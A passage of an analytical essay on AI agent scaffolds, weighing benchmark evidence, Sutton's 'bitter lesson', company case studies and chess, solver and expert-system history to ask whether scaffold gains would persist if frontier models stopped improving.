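Wang and colleagues got the opposite result on the ARC-AGI-3 games. They started from VISTA, a scaffold that helps a model inspect images of the game, and compared three versions on the 25 public games. The first version stayed fixed, the second let the model keep notes, and the third also let it write its own tools, skills and rules during the game.

| | Fixed scaffold | Notes | Notes, skills and tools |
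|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

For both models, the value in the last column is about 80% higher than in the first. The tools accounted for much of the increase. Opus 4.8 wrote about 11 tools per game and used them more than 130 times. In one game, Terra misjudged the size of some symbols and couldn't compare them reliably. With notes alone, it completed one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could write a tool that compared the symbols pixel by pixel, it completed all six levels in 256 actions.

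The 80% overstates how many more levels the models could solve, because the score also depends on how many actions they take. The score for a level is the square of the ratio of the actions a person needs to the actions the agent used, capped slightly above human performance. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25% for the level, and one that takes 1.4 times as many gets 51%. The average number of levels completed per game rose from 4.5 to 6.2 for Opus 4.8 and from 3.5 to 4.8 for Terra, a little under 40% for both. Wang and colleagues also gave each version the same limit of 2,000 game actions, but thinking and running tools that only inspect the game didn't count, so the versions with tools could use more computation.

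Each of these scaffold changes applied to only one game, and nobody tested whether a tool written for one game helps in another. But the ability to write and save tools is itself part of the scaffold, and it was the same for all 25 games. In that sense, one general-purpose addition produced the whole gain over notes alone, which was 18 points for Opus 4.8.

The results were similar, but the gains were smaller, on five long computer games from EdgeBench. Wang and colleagues started from Claude Code and Codex, and had the scaffold reconsidered at regular intervals during a 12-hour run. Opus 4.8 scored 54.7 on average, compared with 48.3 when the scaffold stayed fixed, and GPT-5.4 scored 49.8, compared with 45.9. Each average covers only two runs, and GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with the changing scaffold on two of the five games.

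GPT-6 Astra also improved greatly on ARC-AGI-3 when it used OpenAI's context-management features. ARC Prize's own page, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports a score of 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% with those features. Press reports give the second score as 98.6% when the model works at the same effort in both. The better scaffold therefore brought one of the strongest models available to a nearly perfect score, after engineers had already spent years building scaffolds for agents. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a simple scaffold already captures most of what a frontier model can do.

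But both scores date from the same day, so they don't show what further work on Astra's scaffold would achieve. OpenAI built both the model and the features, and may have trained the model to use them, in which case other models would gain less. Scores on this test also depend on efficiency, so part of the gap may come from wasted actions rather than unsolved levels. The higher score is already 99.9%, which leaves almost no room to measure further gains on ARC-AGI-3.

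### How short the series are

The dispute is about whether gains last for several years, but none of these series spans even one. The Qwen Code releases span about half a year. The searches by Lee and colleagues ran for 10 to 40 rounds, and a run took hours. Wang and colleagues stopped after 10 rounds. In the experiments for *HERO* (2026), a paper on program generation, reruns of Meta-Harness used up their budget after 4 to 11 rounds.

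Short searches can miss gains that take longer to find. On Terminal-Bench 2, the seventh round succeeded after six failures. A search run on only a few dozen tasks also can't uncover the rare failures that a company with many users would meet every day. None of the searches built up the kind of tests, documents and connections to other systems that Lopopolo's team at OpenAI accumulated over five months.

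The benchmarks are also too small to detect slow progress. In the earlier example with 1,000 types of failure, the fifth year of work removed 3% of the original failures. If an agent initially failed a third of its tasks, that would raise its score by one percentage point. With as much noise as the Qwen Code runs had, an experiment would need close to 10,000 runs of each version to detect a gain that small reliably, and Ben Sghaier and colleagues had 100.

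## Do scaffolds follow the "bitter lesson"?

Because the data series are so short, people who expect the gains to run out often argue from the longer history of AI. They usually cite *The Bitter Lesson*, a two-page essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019), which draws a lesson about hand-built systems from 70 years of research.

### What Sutton claimed

Sutton gives four cases. Most chess researchers had tried to program in human understanding, but the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search through possible moves. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining large-scale search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, methods based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical ones, beginning with a competition in the 1970s, and deep learning later relied even less on human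 knowledge. Vision researchers once wrote programs that looked for edges and cylinder-like shapes, but modern neural networks learn from images what to look for, with only a few built-in assumptions.

Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Most researchers work as if the amount available were constant, in which case building in human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it outperform the others. He names search and learning as two methods that seem to keep scaling however much computation they get.

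Sutton's essay claims that hand-built knowledge always helps at first but plateaus in the long run, and can even hold back further progress. It also claims that general methods eventually overtake hand-built ones. His cases are much stronger evidence for the second claim than for the first, because he reports which approach won but not how fast the losing systems were still improving. If a hand-built program scores 50, 55 and 60 in successive years while a general one scores 20, 45 and 80, the hand-built program has been overtaken, but it is still gaining five points a year and has not plateaued.

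### Where the human work goes

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He points out that the networks behind the successes in image labelling have human knowledge in their design. Their designers build in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the picture, because learning it from scratch would take many times more computation. Sutton mentions this assumption too, so on this point they disagree mainly about how much it matters.

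Brooks's broader objection is that researchers have moved human ingenuity from rules into network designs, training methods and labelled data, rather than eliminating it. He describes a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, but the network hadn't learned to recognise colours reliably under changing conditions. Engineers could build in that ability or collect enough labelled images to teach it, and Brooks counts both as human work. He wants comparisons to count the total cost of a solution, including data, hardware and electricity. He also expected the slowing improvement of chips to make Sutton's approach impractical. That prediction has held up less well, because developers spent more money and trained far larger models.

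Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, distinguishes two readings of Sutton. The "hard" reading is that scale is all you need, and the "soft" reading is that approaches built on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches built on computation. She also asks whose knowledge is involved. Language models learn largely from text that people wrote, so when a new model no longer needs a rule in its scaffold, it may have learned the knowledge behind the rule from its training data. A company that can't train the model can't add that knowledge to the training data, so it has to keep the rule.

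### From the scaffold into the weights

Step-by-step reasoning is the clearest case of a technique that became part of the model. Users first asked for it in the prompt, and developers later trained models to reason before answering, as in Qwen3's thinking mode.

Tool use followed a similar course. Lance Martin, an engineer at LangChain, which makes software for building agents, found in 2023 that models could not reliably call tools. According to Martin (2025), tool calling was improving by the end of 2024, and he could then drop a design meant to avoid it.

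Written instructions have also shrunk. Raykar (2025) reports that the standing instructions in Codex's command-line program went from about 300 lines to about 100 when GPT-5 Codex arrived. Claude Code's went from 188 to 169 when Anthropic moved it to Sonnet 4.5. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) suggests that Anthropic had trained some of the quick fixes into the model, but this is an outsider's inference from comparing the two versions. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, makes the broader claim that models "keep absorbing the harness into their weights". A rule can also become unnecessary without being trained into the model, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes overall.

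The largest cut came in July 2026. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports removing over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding tests. For example, the old instructions told the model to write no code comments by default, and never more than one short line, while the new ones tell it to match the surrounding code. The old rule was sometimes wrong, but Anthropic says that older models often wrote incorrect comments without it, so it remains useful for anyone still using those models.

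Some of the deleted text had only moved. Instructions for code review and verification went into separate files, which the model opens when it needs them, and instructions for using tools went into the tool descriptions. Claude Code also gained more tools and an automatic memory. Overall, the scaffold's instructions on how to behave got much shorter, but it gave the model more to work with.

### Three teams that deleted their own work

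*The importance of Agent Harness in 2026* presents three companies as proof that the bitter lesson applies to agents. Manus rewrote its scaffold five times in six months, LangChain redesigned a research agent three times in a year, and Vercel removed 80% of an agent's tools. The companies' own accounts only partly support this claim.

Manus makes a general-purpose agent that works on its own virtual computer. In July, its co-founder Yichao Ji (2025) wrote in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* that the team had rebuilt the scaffold four times, "each time after discovering a better way to shape context", which attributes the rebuilds to better engineering ideas, not better models. In October, an interviewer asked how he removes scaffolding as models improve. According to *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*, he said the team had rebuilt it five times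 since the launch in March, and this time he gave changing models as a reason to keep rebuilding. He added that the biggest improvements had all come from simplifying and from "trusting the model a little more", but gave no figures.

The best-documented change at Manus doesn't fit the bitter lesson. In July, Ji defended having the agent constantly rewrite a to-do list, which kept its goals in the most recent part of its context. By October, he was saying that perhaps a third of the agent's actions in the spring had gone into updating the list. A separate planner agent now manages the plan, so one part of the scaffold replaced another and planning did not move into the model's weights.

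Ji learned his own "bitter lesson" at a previous company, where he trained models from scratch to extract information from text. GPT-3 and a similar general model made those models irrelevant overnight. He chose to build a scaffold at Manus partly because he could improve it in hours instead of weeks.

LangChain's case is closer to what Sutton described. In late 2024, Martin released an agent that wrote research reports by a fixed procedure. One model call split the request into sections, and others researched and wrote the sections in parallel, without calling tools. When models became better at using tools, the agent couldn't benefit, which is the kind of obstruction Sutton warned about. Martin replaced the procedure with a team of agents that could plan their own research. The reports were still disjointed, because each agent wrote its section without seeing the others. Martin fixed that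 with an ordinary scaffold improvement, having the system write the whole report at the end. The final version scored 43.5 on a benchmark of research reports, which put it in the top ten, but he gives no scores for the earlier versions. His account describes three designs and therefore two rebuilds, while *Context Engineering for AI Agents: Part 2* (2025), from the same site as the list of three companies, counts four.

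Vercel, a web hosting company, had an internal agent that turned staff questions into database queries. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* describes how its engineers replaced 17 tools, such as one for finding connections between tables and one for checking query syntax, with two. One runs commands on files that document the data, and the other runs the query. The new version answered all five test questions, up from four. The average time fell from 275 seconds to 77, and token use fell from 102,000 to about 61,000. In the hardest case, the old version failed after 100 steps, while the new one succeeded in 19.

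Vercel concludes that the model had outgrown its tools. But its code shows the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, before and after the change, so the improvement came from the scaffold. Engineers who expect scaffold gains to continue could cite this result as easily as those who cite Sutton, though a difference of one question in five is weak evidence about accuracy. Vercel also doesn't report whether the old tools had ever helped an earlier model. And gains from removing tools soon run out, because an agent with two tools has almost nothing left to remove.

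Vercel's agent also still relied on human knowledge. The engineers say the simple version worked only because people had already documented the data clearly, with consistent names and definitions. They warn that the same design would produce bad queries faster if the data were messy.

None of the three companies reports that its old design had stopped improving. Vercel comes closest, since its engineers were spending more time maintaining the scaffold than improving the agent. They had to patch the scaffold for every unusual case and readjust its constraints for every new model. A team that kept the same model would still need to write the patches but wouldn't need to readjust the constraints.

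Ji tests whether a scaffold is limiting its model by keeping the scaffold fixed and swapping in a stronger model. If performance rises a lot, he considers the design safe for the future. If it doesn't rise, Martin says, the scaffold may be limiting the stronger model. The test can mislead on easy tasks. Jain's improved scaffold wasn't limiting either model, but the stronger one did no better than the cheaper one because neither had any failures left to fix.

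### Which parts the lesson threatens

A scaffold's parts can compensate for a weakness, give access to something, or use more computation. The lesson has different implications for each:

| Kind of part | Likely to be overtaken | Likely to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Compensating | Rules against bad habits, fixed procedures, context resets | Only what corrects weaknesses that newer models still have |
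| Access | Special tools for single operations | Data, logins, permissions, a computer to run programs on |
| Compute | Fixed arrangements of planners, critics and voters | Repeated attempts, search, checks against reliable tests |

Compensating parts match Sutton's description best. They contain an engineer's idea of how the model should work, they help immediately, and a better model can make them useless or harmful. Martin's rule against tool calls and Anthropic's rule on comments both followed this pattern.

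Better models mostly don't replace the parts of a scaffold that provide access, since they still need a login to read new sales figures. Ji similarly writes that raw capability doesn't replace "the need for memory, environment, and feedback". The form of access can still become outdated, as Vercel's specialized tools did, but Vercel says its agent kept its connection to the database through a read-only view.

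Permissions are an even clearer exception, because their purpose is to limit what the agent can do. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026) lists the safeguards an agent needs when it acts on real systems for a user, including a short list of allowed tools, narrowly restricted credentials, human approval before it changes anything, a record of its actions and a way to shut it down. These safeguards may never produce a scaffold gain on a benchmark, but they can be worth keeping indefinitely, even with a capable model that follows instructions well. An owner who wants to be certain that an agent can't delete a database will withhold the permission, however good the model's judgment is.

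The parts of a scaffold that use more computation partly resemble the methods that succeeded in Sutton's history. Trying many solutions and keeping the one that passes a test is a form of search, and in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, it kept improving results when the budget doubled. The bitter lesson therefore doesn't count against all scaffolds, because a scaffold can be the program that runs the search.

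The arrangement of that computation is more vulnerable, because a designer who makes one agent plan, another criticise and a third vote has built in a theory of how to think. A model can use the same computation to reason for longer without that theory, and on AppWorld's hard tasks this worked as well as the best redesigned scaffold.

Automated scaffold search is harder to classify. It fits Sutton's advice that our methods should do the discovering instead of us, and it can use more computation by running for longer. But it may find the kind of built-in knowledge he distrusted, such as the 503-line program's table of where household objects are usually found. Sutton wanted agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". The agents that wrote their own tools while playing unfamiliar games came closer to this, and they gained far more than agents whose scaffolds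 came from searches on coding tasks. A general method can still find little to improve, so Sutton's history doesn't guarantee that automated search will keep producing gains.

### Thin scaffolds or rich ones

Agent builders disagree about how much scaffolding to write. Latent Space's *Is Harness Engineering real?* (2026) calls the two sides "Big Model" and "Big Harness", and compares the question to an old one in finance about how much of a trader's profit comes from her skill and how much from the position and institution she trades from.

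Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, is the best-known advocate of thin scaffolds. His team keeps a framed copy of Sutton's essay on the wall, according to *Scaffolding is tech debt against the next model*, a set of notes on an interview with him. He describes a constant choice between engineering that extends the model's abilities in some area by "maybe 10-20%" and waiting for the next model. BestHub's *Big Model vs Big Harness* puts OpenAI's Noam Brown on the same side because he argues that reasoning models make complex scaffolds unnecessary. METR did not detect any advantage of Claude Code or Codex over its own general scaffolds, which also favours this view.

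Osmani is on the other side, with his rule of turning every mistake into a permanent fix. So is Harrison Chase, LangChain's chief executive, who treats the scaffold as one of the three main parts of an agent, along with the model and its context. In Sequoia Capital's *Owning Your Intelligence Starts With the Harness*, he advises companies to own all three. Their best quantitative evidence is the LangChain coding agent that climbed the Terminal Bench 2.0 rankings. According to Harry Floyd's newsletter, the agent went from 52.8% to 66.5% with GPT-5.2-Codex held fixed, so the new scaffold fixed about 29% of the failures. Both sides have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells models and LangChain sells software for building scaffolds.

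If Cherny's percentages mean points on a test, a gain of nearly 14 points is about what he concedes a scaffold can add. The two sides may therefore disagree less about the size of the gain than about whether building a scaffold is worthwhile when a new model might soon make it unnecessary.

The two sides' products are also more alike than their slogans. Martin says in Chroma's *Lance Martin on the Current State of Agents* (2026) that Claude Code gives its model about a dozen tools and Manus fewer than 20. But Manus's tools give its model access to a whole computer, along with programs the team wrote for the agent and financial data services the company pays for. Raykar contrasts "artisanal" designs, which prescribe the steps, with "bitter-lessoned" ones, which give the model an objective, some tools and an environment in which it can check its own work. Building that environment also takes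 a lot of engineering. The two sides differ most clearly over whether engineers should also tell the model how to do the job.

Cherny's advice makes sense for a team that expects a better model in a few months, because a 15% improvement that lasts only until then may not justify the work. The same improvement would be worth far more if the next model never came.

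## Would the pattern weaken if frontier models stopped improving?

Sutton's essay warns that hand-built systems can plateau and can be overtaken. If frontier models stopped improving, the second danger would mostly disappear for scaffolds, because no stronger model would arrive that could do without their rules. But the gains from scaffolding could still plateau, because a team can run out of useful things to add just as quickly when models aren't improving.

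As chips get cheaper, repeated attempts by the same frozen model could also continue to overtake some elaborate arrangements of planners and critics, at least where a reliable verifier exists.

### Three kinds of halt

Frontier models could stop improving because of a law, an agreement between companies, a shortage of money or a technical limit. The effect on scaffolds depends on what exactly stops.

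In the strictest case, nobody trains a new model or fine-tunes an old one, so the parts of a scaffold that compensate for the model's weaknesses stay useful.

A looser halt would cap large training runs but let fine-tuning and research on algorithms continue. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as reducing the training computation needed for a given capability, through better algorithms or data. If that requirement halved every year, after three years a run at the cap could produce a model that would have needed eight times as much computation at the start. New models would keep making parts of scaffolds unnecessary, though probably more slowly than if computation also grew.

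Frontier models might also stop improving while weaker models catch up. This would differ from a complete freeze mainly for companies that use cheaper models. In Jain's experiment, an improved scaffold made GPT-6 Luna as dependable as GPT-6 Sol on one task. A new model that matched Sol at Luna's price would make that scaffold largely unnecessary, even if no model ever surpassed Sol.

Real proposals can combine these cases. In March 2023, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said this did not mean a pause in AI development in general, and it called for research to make existing systems more accurate and robust. Scaffold work could therefore continue, and laboratories behind the frontier could catch up with GPT-4. It was less clear whether fine-tuning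 could continue, because it might turn a permitted model into a more powerful one.

### What a ban on fine-tuning would cost

*HarnessForge* (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves a scaffold and a model together, which gives some idea of what a complete freeze on model improvement would rule out. In each of three rounds, GPT-5.5 analyzes failed runs, identifies whether planning, tool use or memory was at fault, and writes eight revised scaffolds. Two elimination stages of 200 tasks each narrow these to the best two. The system then fine-tunes the model for each one by training a small add-on to the model's weights on successful runs.

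The success rate of Qwen3-4B, a small model, rose from 69.3% to 77.2% (79 to 88 of 114 tasks) on API-Bank, which tests whether models call software functions correctly. The new scaffold and the fine-tuning together produced this gain, so a freeze would not eliminate all of it. To separate their effects, Chen and colleagues also ran the search without fine-tuning and scored it on ToolHop, whose questions take several tool calls to answer, and SearchQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

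| | ToolHop, scaffold only | ToolHop, scaffold and weights | SearchQA, scaffold only | SearchQA, scaffold and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 41.0 | 41.0 | 34.3 | 34.3 |
| Round 1 | 44.6 | 46.2 | 36.3 | 38.7 |
| Round 2 | 48.7 | 50.8 | 38.3 | 40.3 |
| Round 3 | 50.3 | 52.8 | 39.0 | 42.0 |

After three rounds, improving only the scaffold gave scores 2.6 points lower on ToolHop (5 of 195 questions) and 3 points lower on SearchQA than improving both the scaffold and the weights. It still produced 78% of the gain from improving both on ToolHop and 61% on SearchQA.

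Even these small losses are uncertain. In a separate comparison of training methods, HarnessForge with its default method finished at 50.8% on ToolHop and 71.1% on API-Bank. Both figures are below the main results for either model tested, and Chen and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The scaffold-only columns also show whether gains flattened on held-out tasks over three rounds. The rounds added 3.6, 4.1 and 1.5 points on ToolHop, and 2.0, 2.0 and 0.7 on SearchQA. Fine-tuning didn't prevent the slowdown on ToolHop, where the joint gains were 5.1, 4.6 and 2.1 points. But three rounds are too few to distinguish a plateau from one weak round.

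The scaffold and the weights also adapted to each other. On API-Bank, the final scaffold averaged 71.9% with weights from earlier rounds, about five points lower than with its own weights. If weights froze today, companies would keep any existing fit, but they couldn't retrain a model to suit a redesigned scaffold. Chen and colleagues tested only models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, leaving open whether the fit matters as much for frontier models.

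### How much more scaffold work would be worth doing

A halt would change the value of scaffold work even if it did not change what the work achieves. Suppose that a part of a scaffold saves a company one unit of money a month until something makes it obsolete. If the risk is the same every month and the part lasts L months on average, and the company discounts future savings at 1% a month, the part is worth about

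1 / (0.01 + 1/L).

The next table applies this to invented cases. In the last column, changes in the company's own software and procedures also make the part obsolete after 24 months on average, whatever happens to the models.

| New models make the part obsolete after | Value if nothing else does | Value if the company's own changes also can |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months on average | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| 60 months on average | 37.5 | 14.6 |
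| Never | 100 | 19.4 |

A part that takes 10 units to build would be worth less than that in the first row and more in the other two. If new models would normally replace a part after six months on average, even a six-month pause would raise the value of a part finished on its first day from 5.7 units to about 11, though it would add nothing to the value of one finished on its last day.

We can combine this with the earlier example of an agent with 1,000 types of failure, the most common of which occurs 100 times as often as the hundredth. Suppose every fix takes the same work, and the hundredth fix is barely worth making when parts last six months. The company would fix 100 types and remove 69% of failures. If parts lasted sixty months, each fix would be worth 6.6 times as much, so the company would fix the 662 most common types and remove about 94% of failures. If its own changes also made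 parts obsolete, as in the last column, it would fix about 320 types and remove about 85%.

In this example, the halt gives the company a reason to keep adding fixes for longer, but an hour of engineering is no more productive and the gains flatten exactly as they did before. The extra 562 fixes take more than five times as much work as the first 100, yet remove only another 25% of failures.

### Modern chess programs on old computers

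Software that improved while the computer stayed the same is the closest historical test of whether scaffolding work would keep producing gains on a fixed model. The computer corresponds to the model, and the program to the scaffold. Chess suits this test because programs have long had Elo ratings, on which a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent can expect to score about three quarters of the game points between them.

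*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) took Stockfish 8, a leading chess program from 2016, and limited its search to what older computers could have managed. Based on 10,000 games between Stockfish and either slower copies of itself or older programs, Hippke estimated that it would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips.

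In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) repeated the estimate using records of how fast Stockfish runs on old processors, rather than general speed ratings. This moved the date when Stockfish could have matched Kasparov on an ordinary computer to 1997. Programs of the time reached that level only around 2006, so better software was equivalent to about nine years of hardware progress. The match between search speed and year could be off by a factor of a few, and Hippke had to recompile the program for the oldest machines.

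With the program held fixed, more computation brought diminishing gains. Doubling the search added 335 points at the lowest level tested, but only 14 at the highest. New software kept helping at levels where extra computation added little. If models stopped improving, cheaper chips might therefore be a weaker substitute for better scaffolds than they first appear, at least for a scaffold that already uses a lot of computation.

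Modern software helped less on the slowest machines, just as complex scaffolds did little for the weakest models. Hippke also expects a limit to what any program can do on a very slow computer, and guesses that better software will never be worth more than a thousandfold increase in computation there.

Chess also shows that a few flat years can be misleading. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that chess programs had gained about 50 points a year over four decades, roughly half of it from hardware. But the ratings jumped in 2008 and showed no clear progress in the next five years. Hippke later estimated that Stockfish gained about 700 points on constant hardware over the roughly eight years to 2021. That estimate is probably too high, because matches between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate improvement. Even half that gain would equal seven years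 of progress at the earlier average pace, which included gains from faster hardware.

### Knowledge from newer machines

These tests overstate the software's contribution in one respect, because its developers didn't have to work on old computers. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2021) distinguishes better software from software that is merely better adapted to new machines. He also points out that some of the knowledge in modern programs came from large computers. Those computers worked out perfect play for positions with few pieces, for example, and learned to judge positions from huge numbers of games.

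Hippke considers stored openings and endgames a small influence. A neural network would be a larger one, but the Stockfish version that Hippke ran on simulated old hardware dates from 2016, four years before Stockfish adopted its network. Developers routinely test a change to a chess program with thousands of fast games, which a team with only 1997 computers could not have done on the same scale. The result therefore shows that a 1997 computer could have played much better chess, but not that people limited to such computers would have found out how.

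Programs that rely entirely on neural networks depend on newer machines even more. Hippke estimated that one such program, Leela Chess Zero, could play at a rating of about 3,000 on a 1990s Pentium, though it needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach the same strength. Training the network on such a computer would have been impractical. A scaffold written with the help of a newer model has a similar advantage, because it contains knowledge that people might not have found without that model, and a fixed model can then use it.

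Chess is also easier to improve at than most work people give to AI agents. The rules never change, every game has a clear result, and a computer carries out its program exactly. Programmers wrote something like judgment into their programs as rules for evaluating a position, but they could test each rule over thousands of games. The comparison is fairly close for an agent that fixes bugs with a thorough test suite, and weak for one that chooses research projects.

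### Optimisation software on one machine

Optimisation solvers are closer to ordinary business. They find the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule that uses only the available trucks. Linear programming lets quantities take any value, while mixed-integer programming requires some to be whole numbers, which makes the problems much harder to solve.

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compares solvers from both ends of that period on the same modern computer. On problems that old and new solvers could both finish within a day, the new ones were about nine times as fast for linear programs and 50 times as fast for mixed-integer ones. Software improvements alone therefore made mixed-integer solvers about 22% faster each year, on average, over the 20 years.

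The new solvers also handled problems that had been out of reach. The old solvers could not solve 149 of 240 mixed-integer problems in a standard collection within 24 hours, even on the modern machine. The new ones took 104 seconds on average. More time would probably not have helped the old solvers much, because only 14 problems in the whole study took them between two and 24 hours. In the terms used for scaffolds, this was expansion and not just elicitation, although the computer stayed the same.

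Progress did slow down. Koch and colleagues cite earlier studies of CPLEX, a commercial solver, which give these speed-ups for mixed-integer problems:

| Solvers compared | Period | Total speed-up | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 5.0 and 8.0 | 1997–2002 | about 12 times | 64% |
| CPLEX 8.0 and 12.5 | 2002–2012 | 4.7 times | 17% |
| Best old and best new solver | about 2001–2020 | about 50 times | 22% |

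The studies used different problems, and the middle figure is too low because the older version ran out of time on 732 problems. But the late 1990s were probably a period of unusually fast progress. Koch and colleagues also report that each new idea now helps a smaller share of problems, as we would expect when engineers work through a long list of failures. Still, they found that every release brought significant improvements, so the gains continued through two decades of smaller returns.

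The comparison favours the new solvers in several ways. They could use eight processor cores, while the old ones mostly used one. Developers had also tuned the new solvers to the benchmark problems. For each problem, Koch and colleagues counted only the fastest solver of each generation, though a user would not know in advance which one that was. Some problems were still unsolved, including five from a 2003 collection.

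Solvers may also get attention because they improved so much. Grace warns about this selection bias and prefers competitions planned in advance. In one such series of competitions between programs that test whether a logical formula can be true, performance on fixed hardware rose by only 5–15% a year. Measured progress was much faster on collections of problems chosen afterwards. A scaffold for an arbitrary business task might well improve at the slower rate, or even more slowly.

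Solvers resemble scaffolds because engineers keep adding techniques for particular kinds of problem, and some techniques overlap or support each other. But a solver can prove that its answer is the best one, while most agents work with imperfect verifiers. Solvers also contain nearly all of their method in code. Much of an agent's competence is in the model's weights, so better code can replace a weak step only if somebody knows how to program that step.

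### The expert systems of the 1980s

Expert systems are a less encouraging precedent. Engineers interviewed specialists and wrote the specialists' knowledge down as rules, which a general program applied to new cases. The computer maker DEC used an expert system called XCON to choose compatible parts for customers' orders. XCON was useful for years, but its hundreds of rules grew into thousands, and engineers had to keep revising them because DEC kept changing its products. An expert system that gave good advice on familiar cases could also fail badly on a case slightly outside its rules, because it had no general knowledge to fall back on.

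These systems plateaued because they were brittle and hard to maintain, well before machine learning could take over most of their work. Scaffolds might plateau in a similar way if frontier models stopped improving.

Upkeep alone can cause a plateau. Suppose a team has time for 100 fixes a year, and half of all existing fixes need redoing each year. Once the team has 200 fixes, maintenance takes all its time and it can't add more. In the example with 1,000 types of failure, it would never remove more than 79% of failures, however long the model stayed the same. If only a tenth of the fixes needed redoing each year, the limit would be 1,000 fixes, enough to cover every type. The upkeep caused by new products, laws or procedures wouldn't fall if models stopped improving.

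Scaffolds have some advantages over expert systems. A language model can often handle a case that no rule covers, and agents can do much of the maintenance, as Codex did for Lopopolo's team. But a language model may fail to follow a written rule, whereas an expert system applied its rules exactly.

The three histories suggest that the effect of a halt would depend on the kind of work. Scaffolds for stable tasks with exact automatic tests could improve for many years, as solvers did. Scaffolds that encode one company's changing practices, where nobody can quickly check the results, are closer to XCON. Most agents probably fall in between.

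### Could scaffolds keep improving without newer models?

Much of the recent progress in scaffolding happened while models were also improving, and newer models helped produce it. In HarnessForge, GPT-5.5 designed the scaffolds for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The program that did household chores without calling its small model got its knowledge from Opus 4.8. If frontier models stopped improving, they could still help weaker models in this way, but the strongest model would have no stronger model to draw on.

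The evidence on models that improve their own scaffolds is mixed. Opus 4.8 gained nothing from redesigning its own scaffold for SWE-bench, where it may have had little room to improve, but it did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 games once it could write its own tools. It got new information from the games and turned what it learned into programs, without ideas from a newer model.

Better search methods can also help when the designer stays the same. Chen and colleagues compared HarnessForge with five other scaffold search methods, using GPT-5.5 as the designer for those that needed one. With Qwen3-4B left unchanged, the other methods scored between 29% and 45% on ToolHop, while HarnessForge without fine-tuning scored 50%. So how a search diagnoses failures and selects among candidates seems to matter a great deal. The result needs some caution because Chen and colleagues built HarnessForge and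 adapted the other methods to the test themselves.

A designer that never improves can still draw on new information, because each month of use produces new logs, including logs of rare failures, and people can contribute ideas. Chess programmers relied heavily on one another's ideas. Grace quotes Robert Houdart as crediting two open-source programs with many of the techniques in his program Houdini, which was the top-rated one in 2013. But Grace found no general burst of progress in the ratings that would confirm the benefit of sharing.

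Newer models have also made more complex scaffolds usable, as the latest Qwen and DeepSeek models did with OpenCode. A frozen model can't learn to use a scaffold that is too hard for it, so under a complete freeze scaffolds would probably improve more slowly than they have in recent years. The recent pace may be a better guide to a halt that only caps large training runs, because better models would keep arriving, though they would also keep making old scaffold parts obsolete.
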